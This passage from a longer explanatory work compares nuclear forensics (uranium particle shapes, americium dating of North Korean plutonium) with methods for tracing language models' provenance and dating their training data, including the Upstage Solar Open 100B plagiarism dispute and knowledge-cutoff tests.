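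Enrichment destroys the shape completely, because the plant first turns the oxide into uranium hexafluoride. A fuel factory then converts the enriched hexafluoride back to an oxide by a wet or dry method, which determines the shape of the new particles. The factory presses and bakes this oxide into fuel pellets. When McDonald and colleagues wrote, no published study had confirmed that a finished pellet still carries traces of the powder.

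### Reading a micrograph

A scanning electron microscope can image nearly any solid within hours without destroying it. Chemists noticed in the 1960s that different preparations gave uranium oxide particles different shapes, but for decades they were mainly interested in making dense reactor fuel. Forensic use also required a way to quantify the images, which the Australian investigators did not have.

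In 2019 Schwerdt and colleagues published the beginnings of a reference library covering three uranium oxides, made at the University of Utah from each of the five solids above. Oxides made by different routes looked different by eye, and their particle outlines also differed when measured with a program called MAMA. Other experiments have looked for smaller effects. One team heated unwashed uranyl peroxide at five temperatures between 350 and 550 °C and saw differences between the products. Washing the peroxide first also changed its appearance.

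Whether two uranium powders look different can depend on the magnification. McDonald and colleagues describe uranium oxide from one ore, purified by two industrial processes, AMEX and DAPEX. At a magnification of 100,000 the two powders look much the same, since both consist of rounded particles of similar size. At 25,000 the particles can be seen to clump together differently. Concentrates from the Australian mines Beverley, Ranger and Olympic Dam, by contrast, look only slightly different at 30,000 and clearly different at 100,000.

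The most systematic attempt to infer process settings from micrographs used plutonium. Researchers precipitated plutonium oxalate 76 times according to a statistical plan, varying the concentrations, temperature, timing, source of the oxalic acid and strike direction (which of the two solutions is added to the other). They then heated the products to make plutonium oxide and trained software to infer the settings from the images. The software inferred the acid source and strike direction best. Micrographs therefore reveal some settings better than others, and analysts need experiments like this one to find out which.

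Other teams have trained neural networks to identify the production route of an ore concentrate from an image patch only 256 pixels square. Such a network assigns a route to any image, even one of a powder unlike anything in its training set, so researchers have also worked on calibrating its confidence scores against how often it is right. A court would need more than calibrated confidence scores, and McDonald and colleagues want a method that an expert witness can explain as well as defend with statistics.

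Laboratory samples are also cleaner than seized ones. Smugglers handle powder roughly and store it in damp air for years. In controlled tests, ageing roughened the surface of one uranium oxide, and warmth and humidity made the particles of another grow. McDonald and colleagues think ageing probably explains why the powder from the Australian drug laboratory did not match its reference sample. When analysts mix the powder with a solvent to spread it thinly under the microscope, they may also change how the particles look.

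These results do not link a particle shape to a country. Any mill that follows a given route should get similar particles, whoever owns it. Ammonia and hydrogen peroxide are ordinary industrial chemicals, and a university laboratory in Utah reproduced all five routes at small scale. The shape can still rule out mills that never used the matching route, or contradict a seller's account of how the powder was made.

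### The accusation against Upstage

Upstage presented Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025 as an entry in a South Korean government project to develop domestic AI models. The project had five teams, and the government was about to eliminate some of them. Entrants had to train their models from scratch, without reusing another model's trained weights. According to KoreaTechDesk, a news site on Korean startups, the science ministry judges whether a model meets this requirement by whether its weights began as random numbers and whether the developer can trace all of the training.

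On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, published an analysis claiming that Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He cited similar code and configuration, and a close match between the models' layer-normalisation scales, a type of weight.

These scales are a small part of the model. Each layer of Solar Open 100B represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Before processing the list, the layer rescales the numbers to a standard overall size, then multiplies each by a learned factor, the scale. Ko compared the two models' lists of scales by cosine similarity. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports the result as 96.8 percent, and a later reanalysis found 0.99.

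A cosine that high would be very strong evidence if it came from the large attention matrices, where unrelated models score close to zero. It had more effect because taxpayers were paying for the project. Ko later explained, in The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, that the model was nationally important and he had thought it right to raise the issue quickly, before further checks.

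### Logs, checkpoints and a percentage

Upstage responded the next day with a public session in Seoul's Gangnam district. The technology news site DigitalToday reported that about 70 people from industry and government attended and some 2,000 watched online at the same time. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, showed training logs and checkpoints and said the model's training had started from random weights.

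In the logs, the training error started high and fell gradually while the score on the MMLU knowledge test rose. A model with random weights gives every token about the same probability, so with Solar's vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, its first error should be near the natural logarithm of that number, about 12.2. A model that begins with another's trained weights normally starts much lower. It may also start high if its developer has replaced the tokenizer and given the new tokens random embeddings, but then the error should fall unusually fast. When Upstage later tested a model with partly copied weights, such a head start appeared within the first 20 billion tokens, so the beginning of a log is the most informative part.

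A series of checkpoints is much harder to fake than a log, because training on the stated data has to lead from each checkpoint to the next. An inspector with enough chips could rerun a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next. The session did not include such a rerun, but the records were much better evidence of how Upstage had made the model than anything in Ko's comparison.

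Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. He correctly said that the scales make up only 0.0004 percent of the model. It has two sets of 4,096 scales in each of its 48 layers and one more set at the end, for a total of 397,312 scales among 102.6 billion weights. He also said that the other 99.9996 percent was completely different from other models, but the percentage does not show this. It is the size of the part that Ko compared, and would be the same if the rest of the model were an exact copy.

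Kim also answered the claim that Upstage had reused a tokenizer. GLM's tokenizer has about 150,000 tokens and Solar's has 196,000. They share about 80,000, or 41 percent of Solar's vocabulary, and Kim said that tokenizers of one family usually share more than 70 percent. The same 80,000 tokens are 53 percent of GLM's vocabulary, so the percentage depends on which vocabulary is the denominator. Any large vocabulary includes many common strings, so comparing the order of the merges would have been a sharper test. A developer can also replace a tokenizer, so a different vocabulary would not settle where the weights came from.

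The dispute over code was simpler to explain, because parts of the code Upstage had published for running the model came from an open-source collection maintained by Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. Kim said that the licence allowed this and that Upstage had since corrected the wording of its attribution. The code for running a model is separate from its weights, and many unrelated models run on the same software.

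### Why lists of positive numbers look alike

Kim objected mainly to the use of cosine similarity, which he compared to opening two English dictionaries and remarking on how alike they are.

Take three lists of four scales each. A and B come from unrelated models, and C is A after a little further training.

- A = (0.80, 1.00, 1.20, 1.00)
- B = (1.00, 1.20, 1.00, 0.80)
- C = (0.82, 1.01, 1.19, 0.98)

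The cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. For A and B, the products add up to 4.00, and each list has a length of √4.08. The cosine is 4.00 / 4.08, or 0.98, although the two patterns have nothing in common. A is low in the first entry and high in the third, where B is average.

The Pearson correlation first subtracts each list's average, which is 1 in all three cases. A becomes (−0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) and B becomes (0, 0.2, 0, −0.2). Every product is then zero, so the correlation is also zero.

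| Pair | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, unrelated | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| A and C, one derived from the other | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cosine is high for A and B because both lists point mainly in the direction (1, 1, 1, 1). If the entries of both lists spread around their average by the same fraction c, and the correlation between the lists is r, then

cosine = (1 + r c²) / (1 + c²).

When c is 0.1, unrelated lists have a cosine of 0.99, lists with the same pattern have a cosine of 1.00, and lists with exactly opposite patterns still have a cosine of 0.98. Unrelated lists would produce the 96.8 percent in the press reports if their entries spread by about 18 percent.

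Layer-normalisation scales are lists of this sort. They usually start at 1, and in most language models they stay positive and fairly close together throughout training. The entries of an attention matrix are about equally often positive and negative, so they average close to zero, and cosine and correlation are nearly equal. The same measure can therefore work well on some weights in a model and fail on others.

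### The reanalysis and its controls

Sionic AI's reanalysis corrected the first analysis by subtracting the averages, and added the comparison it had needed. With the averages subtracted, the correlation between the scales of Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air fell from 0.99 to about 0.01.

For comparison, the scales of INTELLECT-3, a known derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, correlate with GLM's at nearly 1.0, so the test can detect inheritance. Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated Microsoft model, had a correlation of 0.02 but a cosine of 0.99. By cosine, Ko's original measure, it therefore matched as well as GLM, the model he had accused Upstage of copying.

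Chance alone would produce correlations about as large as those of the disputed pair and the unrelated pair. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a correlation within 1/√4096, or about 0.016, of zero. A real resemblance would stand out clearly even at a correlation of 0.1.

A background population of one model, Phi-3.5-MoE, was enough to expose the error because the false alarm was so large. Setting a threshold for borderline cases, such as a correlation of 0.05, would require many pairs of unrelated models with lists of equal length, including pairs that share a recipe.

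The reanalysis concludes that normalisation scales alone are not enough to determine whether one model descends from another, and refers to fuller methods such as HuRef. A developer could reset all 397,312 scales and retrain them with little compute while keeping every other inherited weight. Reordering the model's internal coordinates, which HuRef guards against, would also reduce the correlation to about zero, even in a complete copy.

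The match between INTELLECT-3 and GLM, like the fine-tuned models in HonestAGI's test, does not show how much correlation would remain after trillions of tokens of further training. So the near-zero correlation removes Ko's evidence for copying, but evidence that there was no copying has to come from elsewhere, mainly the checkpoints and logs.

Kevin Ko, a machine learning researcher at the Korean internet company Kakao, also posted that Solar Open 100B was not derived from GLM-4.5-Air. Ko Suk-hyun accepted that cosine similarity between layers was a poor basis for his claim that it was, and DigitalToday reported that he apologized for publishing the claim without checking the evidence more rigorously.

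Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, told KoreaTechDesk that cosine similarity alone cannot establish plagiarism and called for checks based on variances and distributions. HonestAGI based its case against Pangu Pro MoE on such a check, which compared how widely the weights spread in each layer, but a shared training recipe might produce the same spreads in two models that have no weights in common.

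### What Upstage did take from GLM

Ko had made the same point while retreating from his first claim. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, he deleted his report and then wrote that it was natural for the two models' token embeddings to have almost the same distribution, because their structure and training code were nearly identical. He instead accused Upstage of using most of GLM's training code without saying so. Upstage replied that large developers do not publish their training code, so it could not have reused Zhipu's.

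The second accusation is only about method, and Upstage partly agrees with it. Upstage wrote in its technical report, dated three days after the session, that the team kept its expert configuration, which uses nine of 129 experts per token, close to the proven designs of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The team also looked at how GLM-4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 spread work evenly among the experts. It tried one of the two techniques alone on a small prototype, found that the early layers stayed unbalanced, and adopted both.

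The report also lists differences. GLM-4.5 begins with ordinary dense layers, while Solar uses experts in every layer. Upstage counts its expert width of 1,280 and its large vocabulary among the choices that set Solar apart from GLM-4.5 and three other models. An investigator can check the widths directly in the tensor files. Someone who started from GLM's weights would have had to cut or rebuild every expert to fit Solar's width. Upcycling shows that this is possible, but resizing the experts gives up much of the benefit of copying.

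So the architecture shows that Upstage's engineers had studied GLM-4.5, as they say themselves, but it would look the same whether or not they had loaded GLM's weights.

Another case in the same government project soon followed, and this one did concern weights. On 15 January the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had passed the first round and that Naver Cloud, one of the favourites, had not. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry found that Naver had used the encoder weights of Alibaba's Qwen model without modification. The encoder turns images into numbers for the language model. Naver replied that it had its own encoder. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* describes the fault more broadly, as fine-tuning existing overseas models.

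The ministry accepted that open-source components are common but, according to DigitalToday, required developers to initialise the weights and then train them. Unmodified weights match their source exactly, so an investigator with both files need not choose between cosine similarity and correlation or estimate how often unrelated models would agree. Naver's benchmark results were good enough to pass. Upstage also survived the second cut in August, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

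### Recovering the training settings

The architecture is visible in the files, but most of the training recipe is not. Its settings include the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the learning rate (which sets the size of each change), the batch size (the amount of text processed before each change) and regularisation such as weight decay. If a developer publishes these settings, an inspector may want to check them.

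Researchers have approached this problem by training many small networks with known settings, a collection they call a model zoo, then training a second program to predict a network's properties from its weights. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) summarises this line of work. In 2020 Unterthiner and colleagues showed that simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as their average and spread, can predict a network's accuracy without running it on any data. In 2021 researchers compressed whole checkpoints into short numerical codes, from which a program could predict accuracy, the number of passes through the data and the training settings.

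Städeli and colleagues extend the method to networks still in training. They try to forecast the later accuracy of image classifiers in nine zoos, some varying only in random seed and others in training settings or width. Weight statistics best predicted accuracy five passes ahead, and the compressed codes best predicted final accuracy. This is good evidence that weights contain information about the state of training, but only indirect evidence about the recipe, because the predictors forecast accuracy and each learned from other networks in the same zoo.

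An investigator examining a large language model has no such zoo. One of the collections Städeli and colleagues used contains 192 networks. Training 192 models the size of Solar Open 100B with different settings would take about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 35 years on Upstage's 480 chips at 66 days per model. A zoo of small language models would be feasible to train, but a predictor trained on it would have to work on a model thousands of times larger. The experiments on image classifiers do not test this or show whether one could recover a learning rate or batch size from the weights of a large language model with useful accuracy.

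The usual training methods do leave some traces that an investigator could calculate without a zoo. The clearest one is the shrinking embedding of an unused token, which Land and Bartolo used to find under-trained tokens. If the model has separate tables for reading and predicting, and the developer used the common optimiser AdamW, the embedding shrinks at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. Over a whole run, its size falls by a factor of about

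exp(−λ × sum of the learning rates over all steps),

where λ is the decay setting. With λ = 0.1, an average learning rate of 0.0001 and 400,000 steps, the exponent is −4 and the embedding ends at about 2 percent of its starting size. The starting size is often in the configuration file. But a run with twice the learning rate and half as many steps gives the same 2 percent, and the trace is absent if the developer exempted the embeddings from decay.

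A second trace comes from weight matrices whose output the network normalises immediately, so their length has no effect on the result. Each training step moves such a matrix roughly at right angles to its current direction, which lengthens it slightly, and weight decay shortens it. After enough steps the two effects balance. Under AdamW, which changes every weight by a similar amount, the average squared weight settles near η / (2λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. For η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, the typical weight is about 0.022. Doubling both settings gives the same value, so an investigator can learn only their ratio.

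The two measurements give two equations for three unknowns: the learning rate, the decay and the number of steps. Developers also lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which makes both equations less exact. An investigator who knew one of the three from another source could roughly estimate the other two.

The third trace appears in mixture-of-experts models. One balancing technique that Upstage adopted gives every expert a bias, a stored number that makes the model more or less likely to choose that expert. In the usual version, the training program raises the bias of an underused expert by a fixed step and lowers that of an overused one by the same step. Each final bias should then be a whole multiple of the step, provided the developer kept the step constant and stored the numbers precisely enough. Upstage reports a coefficient of 0.001. If that is the step, anyone can check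 whether the published biases are multiples of it. A match would confirm the reported coefficient, but any other developer who chose the same step would leave the same trace.

### Methods that anyone can use

The causes of these signatures are well understood in outline in both fields. Chemistry explains why ammonia and peroxide produce different particles, and a model can run only if its tensors have the sizes its architecture requires. How a particular setting affects a particular feature is less certain. For plutonium oxide, researchers had to run 76 precipitations to learn which settings they could recover, and an experiment of that design would be far too expensive with large language models.

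These signatures identify a method. Any mill that used the same route could have produced a given particle shape, and any developer who read the same technical reports could have chosen a given expert layout. The number of developers sharing a layout can grow quickly, because anyone can copy a published design and developers have good reason to prefer one that has already worked. Similar architecture was therefore a poor reason to suspect Upstage, and it will become a poorer one as designs converge. An unusual feature, such as a width that no other developer uses, is stronger evidence, but it too becomes common once a successful model has it.

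Architecture is more durable than particle shape in one respect, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves every tensor the same size, while a single conversion to hexafluoride removes the uranium's original shape. To remove the architecture, a developer has to rebuild the model, for example by upcycling it, or distil it into a new one, whose layout need not resemble the teacher's.

A mill can make its powder resemble another's without forgery by using the same precipitant and furnace temperature, and a developer can make a model resemble GLM by following GLM's published design and training the model honestly. Investigators who see a resemblance between two models still have to examine the individual weights or the checkpoints to find out whether anything passed from one to the other.

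## Age dating and knowledge cutoffs: North Korean plutonium and dated language models

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material, as its new safeguards agreement required, and declared about 90 grams of plutonium. Its officials said that engineers had separated all of it from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in the spring of 1990. They said the rods came from a small reactor at Yongbyon and were processed at a plant on the same site, which they called the Radiochemical Laboratory. No North Korean official had publicly acknowledged producing plutonium before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Says It Made Plutonium*.

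Inspectors wiped the insides of the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium, and laboratories measured the americium-241 in the dust. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the amount shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) reports that the results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Fedchenko notes that some accounts add early 1992.

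Particle shape and model architecture give little information about dates, because a mill or a developer can use one method for years. Investigators can date plutonium by its radioactive decay, but to date a model from its weights, they have to rely on traces of the events described in its training text.

### How the americium clock works

Every radioactive isotope has a decay constant λ, which is 0.693 divided by its half-life. Let P be the number of plutonium-241 atoms (the parent) and D the number of americium-241 atoms (the decay product), with decay constants λP and λD. P only falls, while D grows as plutonium decays and shrinks as americium decays at its own, slower rate.

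- Rate of change of P = −λP × P
- Rate of change of D = λP × P − λD × D

If the plant removed all the americium at time zero and left P₀ atoms of plutonium-241, the solution for americium is

D = P₀ × λP / (λP − λD) × (e^(−λD t) − e^(−λP t)).

By then P₀ × e^(−λP t) atoms of plutonium-241 are left. Dividing the first number by the second gives the ratio R that the laboratory measures:

R = λP / (λP − λD) × (e^((λP − λD) t) − 1).

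Solving for t gives the age:

t = ln(1 + R (λP − λD) / λP) / (λP − λD).

P₀ has cancelled out, so the analyst doesn't need to know how much plutonium there was to begin with.

Plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.35 years and americium-241 one of about 433 years, so their decay constants, λP and λD, are 0.0483 and 0.0016 per year. If the laboratory finds one americium atom for every ten of plutonium-241, R is 0.10 and the age is t = ln(1 + 0.10 × 0.0467 / 0.0483) / 0.0467 = 0.0923 / 0.0467, or about 2.0 years.

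| Time since purification | Americium-241 per plutonium-241 atom |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.049 |
| 2 years | 0.101 |
| 3 years | 0.156 |

About five americium atoms form each year for every hundred atoms of plutonium-241, so campaigns a year apart are easy to distinguish. If all the dust at Yongbyon had come from one campaign in March 1990, every swipe should have had an americium-to-plutonium-241 ratio near 0.12 in mid-1992.

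A swipe that picks up dust from several campaigns gives an average age. If it held equal amounts of plutonium-241 from campaigns one and three years old, its ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 would be about 0.10, the same as for two-year-old plutonium. An analyst who measured the whole swipe at once would wrongly infer a campaign two years ago. Laboratories can avoid this error by dating particles separately, because plutonium decays fast enough for them to date particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

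Uranium is much harder to date than plutonium. Two years after purification, a sample contains only about six atoms of thorium-230 for every million atoms of its parent, uranium-234, and laboratories cannot date small uranium particles at all. Uranium-238 and its descendant uranium-234 cannot be used for dating because both are uranium, so chemical purification does not separate them or reset their ratio.

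### Leftover americium and clocks that disagree

The age equation assumes that the plant removed every atom of americium. If some stayed behind, with a ratio R₀ on the first day, the calculated age is too high by

ln(1 + R₀ (λP − λD) / λP) / (λP − λD),

which is the age equation applied to the residue itself. A residue of 0.05 adds one year, and the error stays at one year however long the plutonium sits in storage.

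Detecting this error requires comparing more than one of plutonium's decay clocks. Plutonium-239 decays into uranium-235, plutonium-240 into uranium-236 and plutonium-238 into uranium-234. After two years, decay has produced about 57 atoms of uranium-235 for every million of plutonium-239. If the plant removed all the americium but left another 29 atoms of uranium-235 per million, the uranium-235 clock gives an age of three years while the americium clock gives the correct two. Residue can only make a sample look older, so the younger age is closer to the truth, provided nothing has entered or left the sample since separation.

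According to that chapter in Fedchenko's book, the separation was certainly complete if all four clocks agree. This is why the agreement among the nine clocks on the Bulgarian uranium is reassuring. By contrast, leftover thorium probably made the Australian ore concentrate look too old. The traditional method for plutonium uses gamma rays to measure only the americium. It is quick and leaves the sample intact, but some americium often remains after purification, and the method cannot distinguish it from americium that formed later.

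Accounts of the North Korean case mention only the americium clock, so the dates may be somewhat too early. Leftover americium might make plutonium from 1990 look as if it came from 1989, but not as if it came from 1991, so the 1991 date is the hardest to reconcile with the declaration.

Even that date does not prove that North Korea had more plutonium than it declared, because every purification resets the date. If technicians had purified the 1990 plutonium again in 1991, the americium would date the second purification. A second purification would still contradict the claim of a single campaign.

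Other measurements suggested that there was more plutonium. If the plutonium product and the plutonium left in the waste came from the same fuel rods, their isotope ratios should have been identical. According to Fedchenko, the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 reportedly differed by 0.5 to 1 percent, which a mass spectrometer can measure. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared the product and the waste to two gloves that did not match. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the product, the waste and the declared history of the fuel were inconsistent with each other and with a single campaign.

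North Korea replied that old waste from a small separation in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the glove-box measurements.

None of these measurements showed how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA could not tell whether it was grams or kilograms, and Albright's figure of 6 to 13 kilograms also draws on information from intelligence agencies. Inspectors asked to visit two sites where they suspected North Korea had hidden reprocessing waste, and North Korea refused. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance.

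Analysts can also use a sample's plutonium isotopes to determine when irradiation stopped. Plutonium-241 decays much faster than plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, so its share falls from the day the fuel leaves the reactor. Chemical purification does not change that share, so comparing it with a reactor simulation gives the date. The americium in the same sample gives the date of the last purification.

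Such dates would matter under a treaty that banned new plutonium for weapons but left existing stocks alone, since inspectors would have to tell old material from new. A limit on AI training would raise a similar question about any undeclared model. Investigators also need at least a rough date to estimate training compute from test scores.

### Asking the model

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Many developers publish this date. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked 35 models for their cutoffs and compared the answers with the developers' dates and with the models' results on questions about the news.

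The answers were often far off. OpenAI puts the cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, at July 2024, but the model answered September 2021. So did the smaller gpt-oss-20b and OpenChat 3.5, a model from another developer. September 2021 is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and people have copied ChatGPT conversations all over the web. The later models may have learned from these that an AI system gives this date when asked for its cutoff.

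*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) shows how a model acquires such answers, using the related question of what year it is now. The experiment used OLMo2, a fully open model with public checkpoints. Before fine-tuning, the version with 1 billion parameters gave widely scattered answers to ten differently worded requests for the year, with an average of 2011. After fine-tuning on example conversations, all its answers were 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data.

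The team then added the same number to every year in that data and fine-tuned the model again. When they added 200 years, the model gave the year as 2223. When they removed the years altogether, its answers were still consistent, but the year was 2021. The year a model gives is therefore mostly evidence about its fine-tuning data, which can be a tiny part of the data the developer used.

Published cutoffs are not reliable enough for forensic work either. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish them to warn users about outdated answers, and that the date may cover only pretraining. Text collected later for fine-tuning can contain newer facts. Some developers, such as Mistral, give no date.

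Paleka and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. After they wrote in its instructions that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. The two governments announced on 8 November that the meeting would take place, so the training data may extend past October. But newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October, and the researchers concede that the model could have guessed the date.

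### Perplexity and the tense of a verb

Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced a way of dating a model without asking it in *Dated Data* (2024). It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to the tokens of a two-token text, the text has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Texts that resemble the training data have lower perplexity. The investigator collects versions of the same documents from successive months, measures the model's perplexity on each month's versions, and looks for the month with the lowest perplexity. This requires the model's probabilities, which many closed models do not provide.

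The estimated dates tend to be too early. Cheng's team, as summarised by Pęzik and colleagues, found two reasons. Recent web crawls are full of outdated pages, and developers fail to remove all the near-duplicates. If the training data contains a 2019 version of an article many times and the 2023 version once, the model will predict the 2019 version better. Old copies therefore make the estimated cutoff too early, much as leftover americium makes plutonium appear older than it is.

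Van Adrichem and colleagues propose an alternative based on verb tense. They give a model a prompt such as "In 1960 there" and measure the probabilities of the next word. Text about past years mostly continues with "was" or "were", and text about future years with "will". For each year from 1950 to 2050, they compare the total probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the past forms are less likely is the model's implicit present. Adding a month to the prompt gives a finer estimate.

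They tried both methods on 13 models that had not been fine-tuned and whose data cutoffs are known. Some of the results follow.

| Model | Data cutoff | Perplexity | Tense, by year | Tense, by month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 2022 | January 2023 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 | January 2023 |
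| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | April 2023 |
| OLMo2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 | January 2029 |

Perplexity estimates were off by 2.71 years on average and too early for all 13 models. The tense test was off by 0.85 years with the yearly prompt and 0.75 years with the monthly one. OLMo2 7B accounts for more than half of the total error with the monthly prompt, and without that model the average error is about five months.

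The method does improve on perplexity, but the test was fairly easy. The 13 models have only two cutoff years, 2020 and 2023, and guessing 2023 for all of them would give an average error of 1.15 years. Five of the models were also trained on a single dataset, the Pile. Still, the method dated all five models with a 2020 cutoff to 2019 or 2020 and the other eight to 2021 or later, so it does separate older models from newer ones. It may not separate models a year apart.

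The implied year comes from the pretraining text, as the OLMo2 checkpoints show. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained OLMo2 in two stages, first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, better one. The 1-billion-parameter model's implied year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. Counting years and verb tenses in samples of the two datasets gave a similar jump.

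The implied year is also much harder to change than the stated one. The team tested a model fine-tuned to use a current year given in its instructions, trying each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model's stated year matched the instructed year 94.6 percent of the time. Its implied year matched 1.7 percent of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Fine-tuning OLMo2 on data with shifted years had mixed effects.

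| Year the team aimed for | Year the model states | Year its verb tenses imply |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

Fine-tuning moved the implied year forward by a few decades but never earlier than 2020, so making an old model look new seems easier than the reverse. Directly editing the weights that link years to tenses, a form of forgery, worked in both directions.

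### Questions about dated events

The test by Pęzik and colleagues works on closed models too, because it needs only their answers. It has four steps.

1. Collect about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, and have a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draft some 8,400 questions from them.
2. Check the questions by hand and keep those that nobody could have answered before the event. The researchers rejected a question about the date of a public holiday, for instance. They kept 1,713 questions, about seven for each week.
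3. Put every question to the model under test, with instructions to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. DeepSeek-V3 grades each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one.
4. Arrange the scores by date and let an algorithm find the points where the average drops.

In a sample of 500 questions, the grades agreed well with those of two human annotators, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.81 and 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

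The algorithm in the fourth step divides the scores into segments, each with its own average, and accepts a new division only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. For example, the scores 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 have an average of 1, and the squared differences from it add up to 4. Dividing the scores after the third one gives two averages, 1.67 and 0.33, and reduces the sum to 1.33. The improvement of 2.67 exceeds a penalty of 2, so the algorithm accepts the division. No further division could reduce the sum by more than 1.33, so the algorithm stops after finding one drop.

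| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in the test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
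| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |

The last drop often comes within a few months of the developer's cutoff, usually before it. This is expected because people keep writing about an event for years, so a dataset that ends in August contains little text about July. For gpt-oss-120b the gap is ten months, and its scores were low throughout.

A model's size also affects the estimated date. Google gives the same cutoff for both Gemma models, but the smaller one's scores drop four months earlier. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored so low in every period that the algorithm found no drop. An investigator might date a small model's training data too early because the model retained little of the most recent text.

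A few correct answers about a period are weak evidence that a model's training data covers it. Pęzik and colleagues tested a Polish model on 252 questions about events after its cutoff, and 20 of its answers (8 percent) still got full marks, because of either lucky guesses or grading errors. At that rate, a model would get three or more of a week's seven questions right by chance about 1.4 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one such week in 36 is 39 percent. An investigator would need many more questions about a given month to show that a model's data extends to it.

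### A date without a clock

Americium accumulates in stored plutonium, but a model's weights do not change in storage, so nothing in them indicates how long they have been stored. The evidence for a model's date all comes from its training text. It resembles the Vegemite jar in the Australian case, which nobody could have filled before the first jars of that kind existed.

A model's data collection cannot have ended before the most recent event in its training data. If the model can be downloaded, collection also cannot have ended after its release, because nobody can change the copies others already have. For a model found on a seized computer, the day inspectors find it sets the same limit. The release date is a less certain limit for a closed model, since the company can replace the weights behind a product name, although Paleka and colleagues write that nearly all providers issue a new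 version name when they do. Products can also supply newer facts in their instructions, as Anthropic's Claude chat service reportedly did with the result of the 2024 American election, so an investigator should test the model without those instructions.

For Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, the two limits are about five months apart. For gpt-oss-120b, they are 13 months apart if OpenAI's cutoff is right, and almost two years apart if the only evidence is the drop in the model's scores. Neither limit shows when training began, because a developer may start pretraining while still collecting data for the next stage.

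The interval between the end of a model's training data and its release can be long for innocent reasons. Pythia came out in 2023, but its training data, the Pile, ends in September 2020. Its developers wanted models that researchers could compare, and a fixed public dataset suited that purpose. A developer might also prefer older text because it contains less writing by other AI models. Dating Pythia by its training text alone would place it with GPT-J, which came out two years earlier.

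Later training adds newer facts to a model whose pretraining may have ended long before. GPT-3.5 has a stated cutoff of September 2021, and its scores on news questions fall sharply at that date, then fall again in April 2022. The model had evidently learned something about the months in between, possibly from fine-tuning data.

### What two cutoffs in one model may mean

Claude Sonnet 4's scores averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then continued with a more limited selection of newer text. If so, the published cutoff of January 2025 does not reflect a decline that began almost two years earlier.

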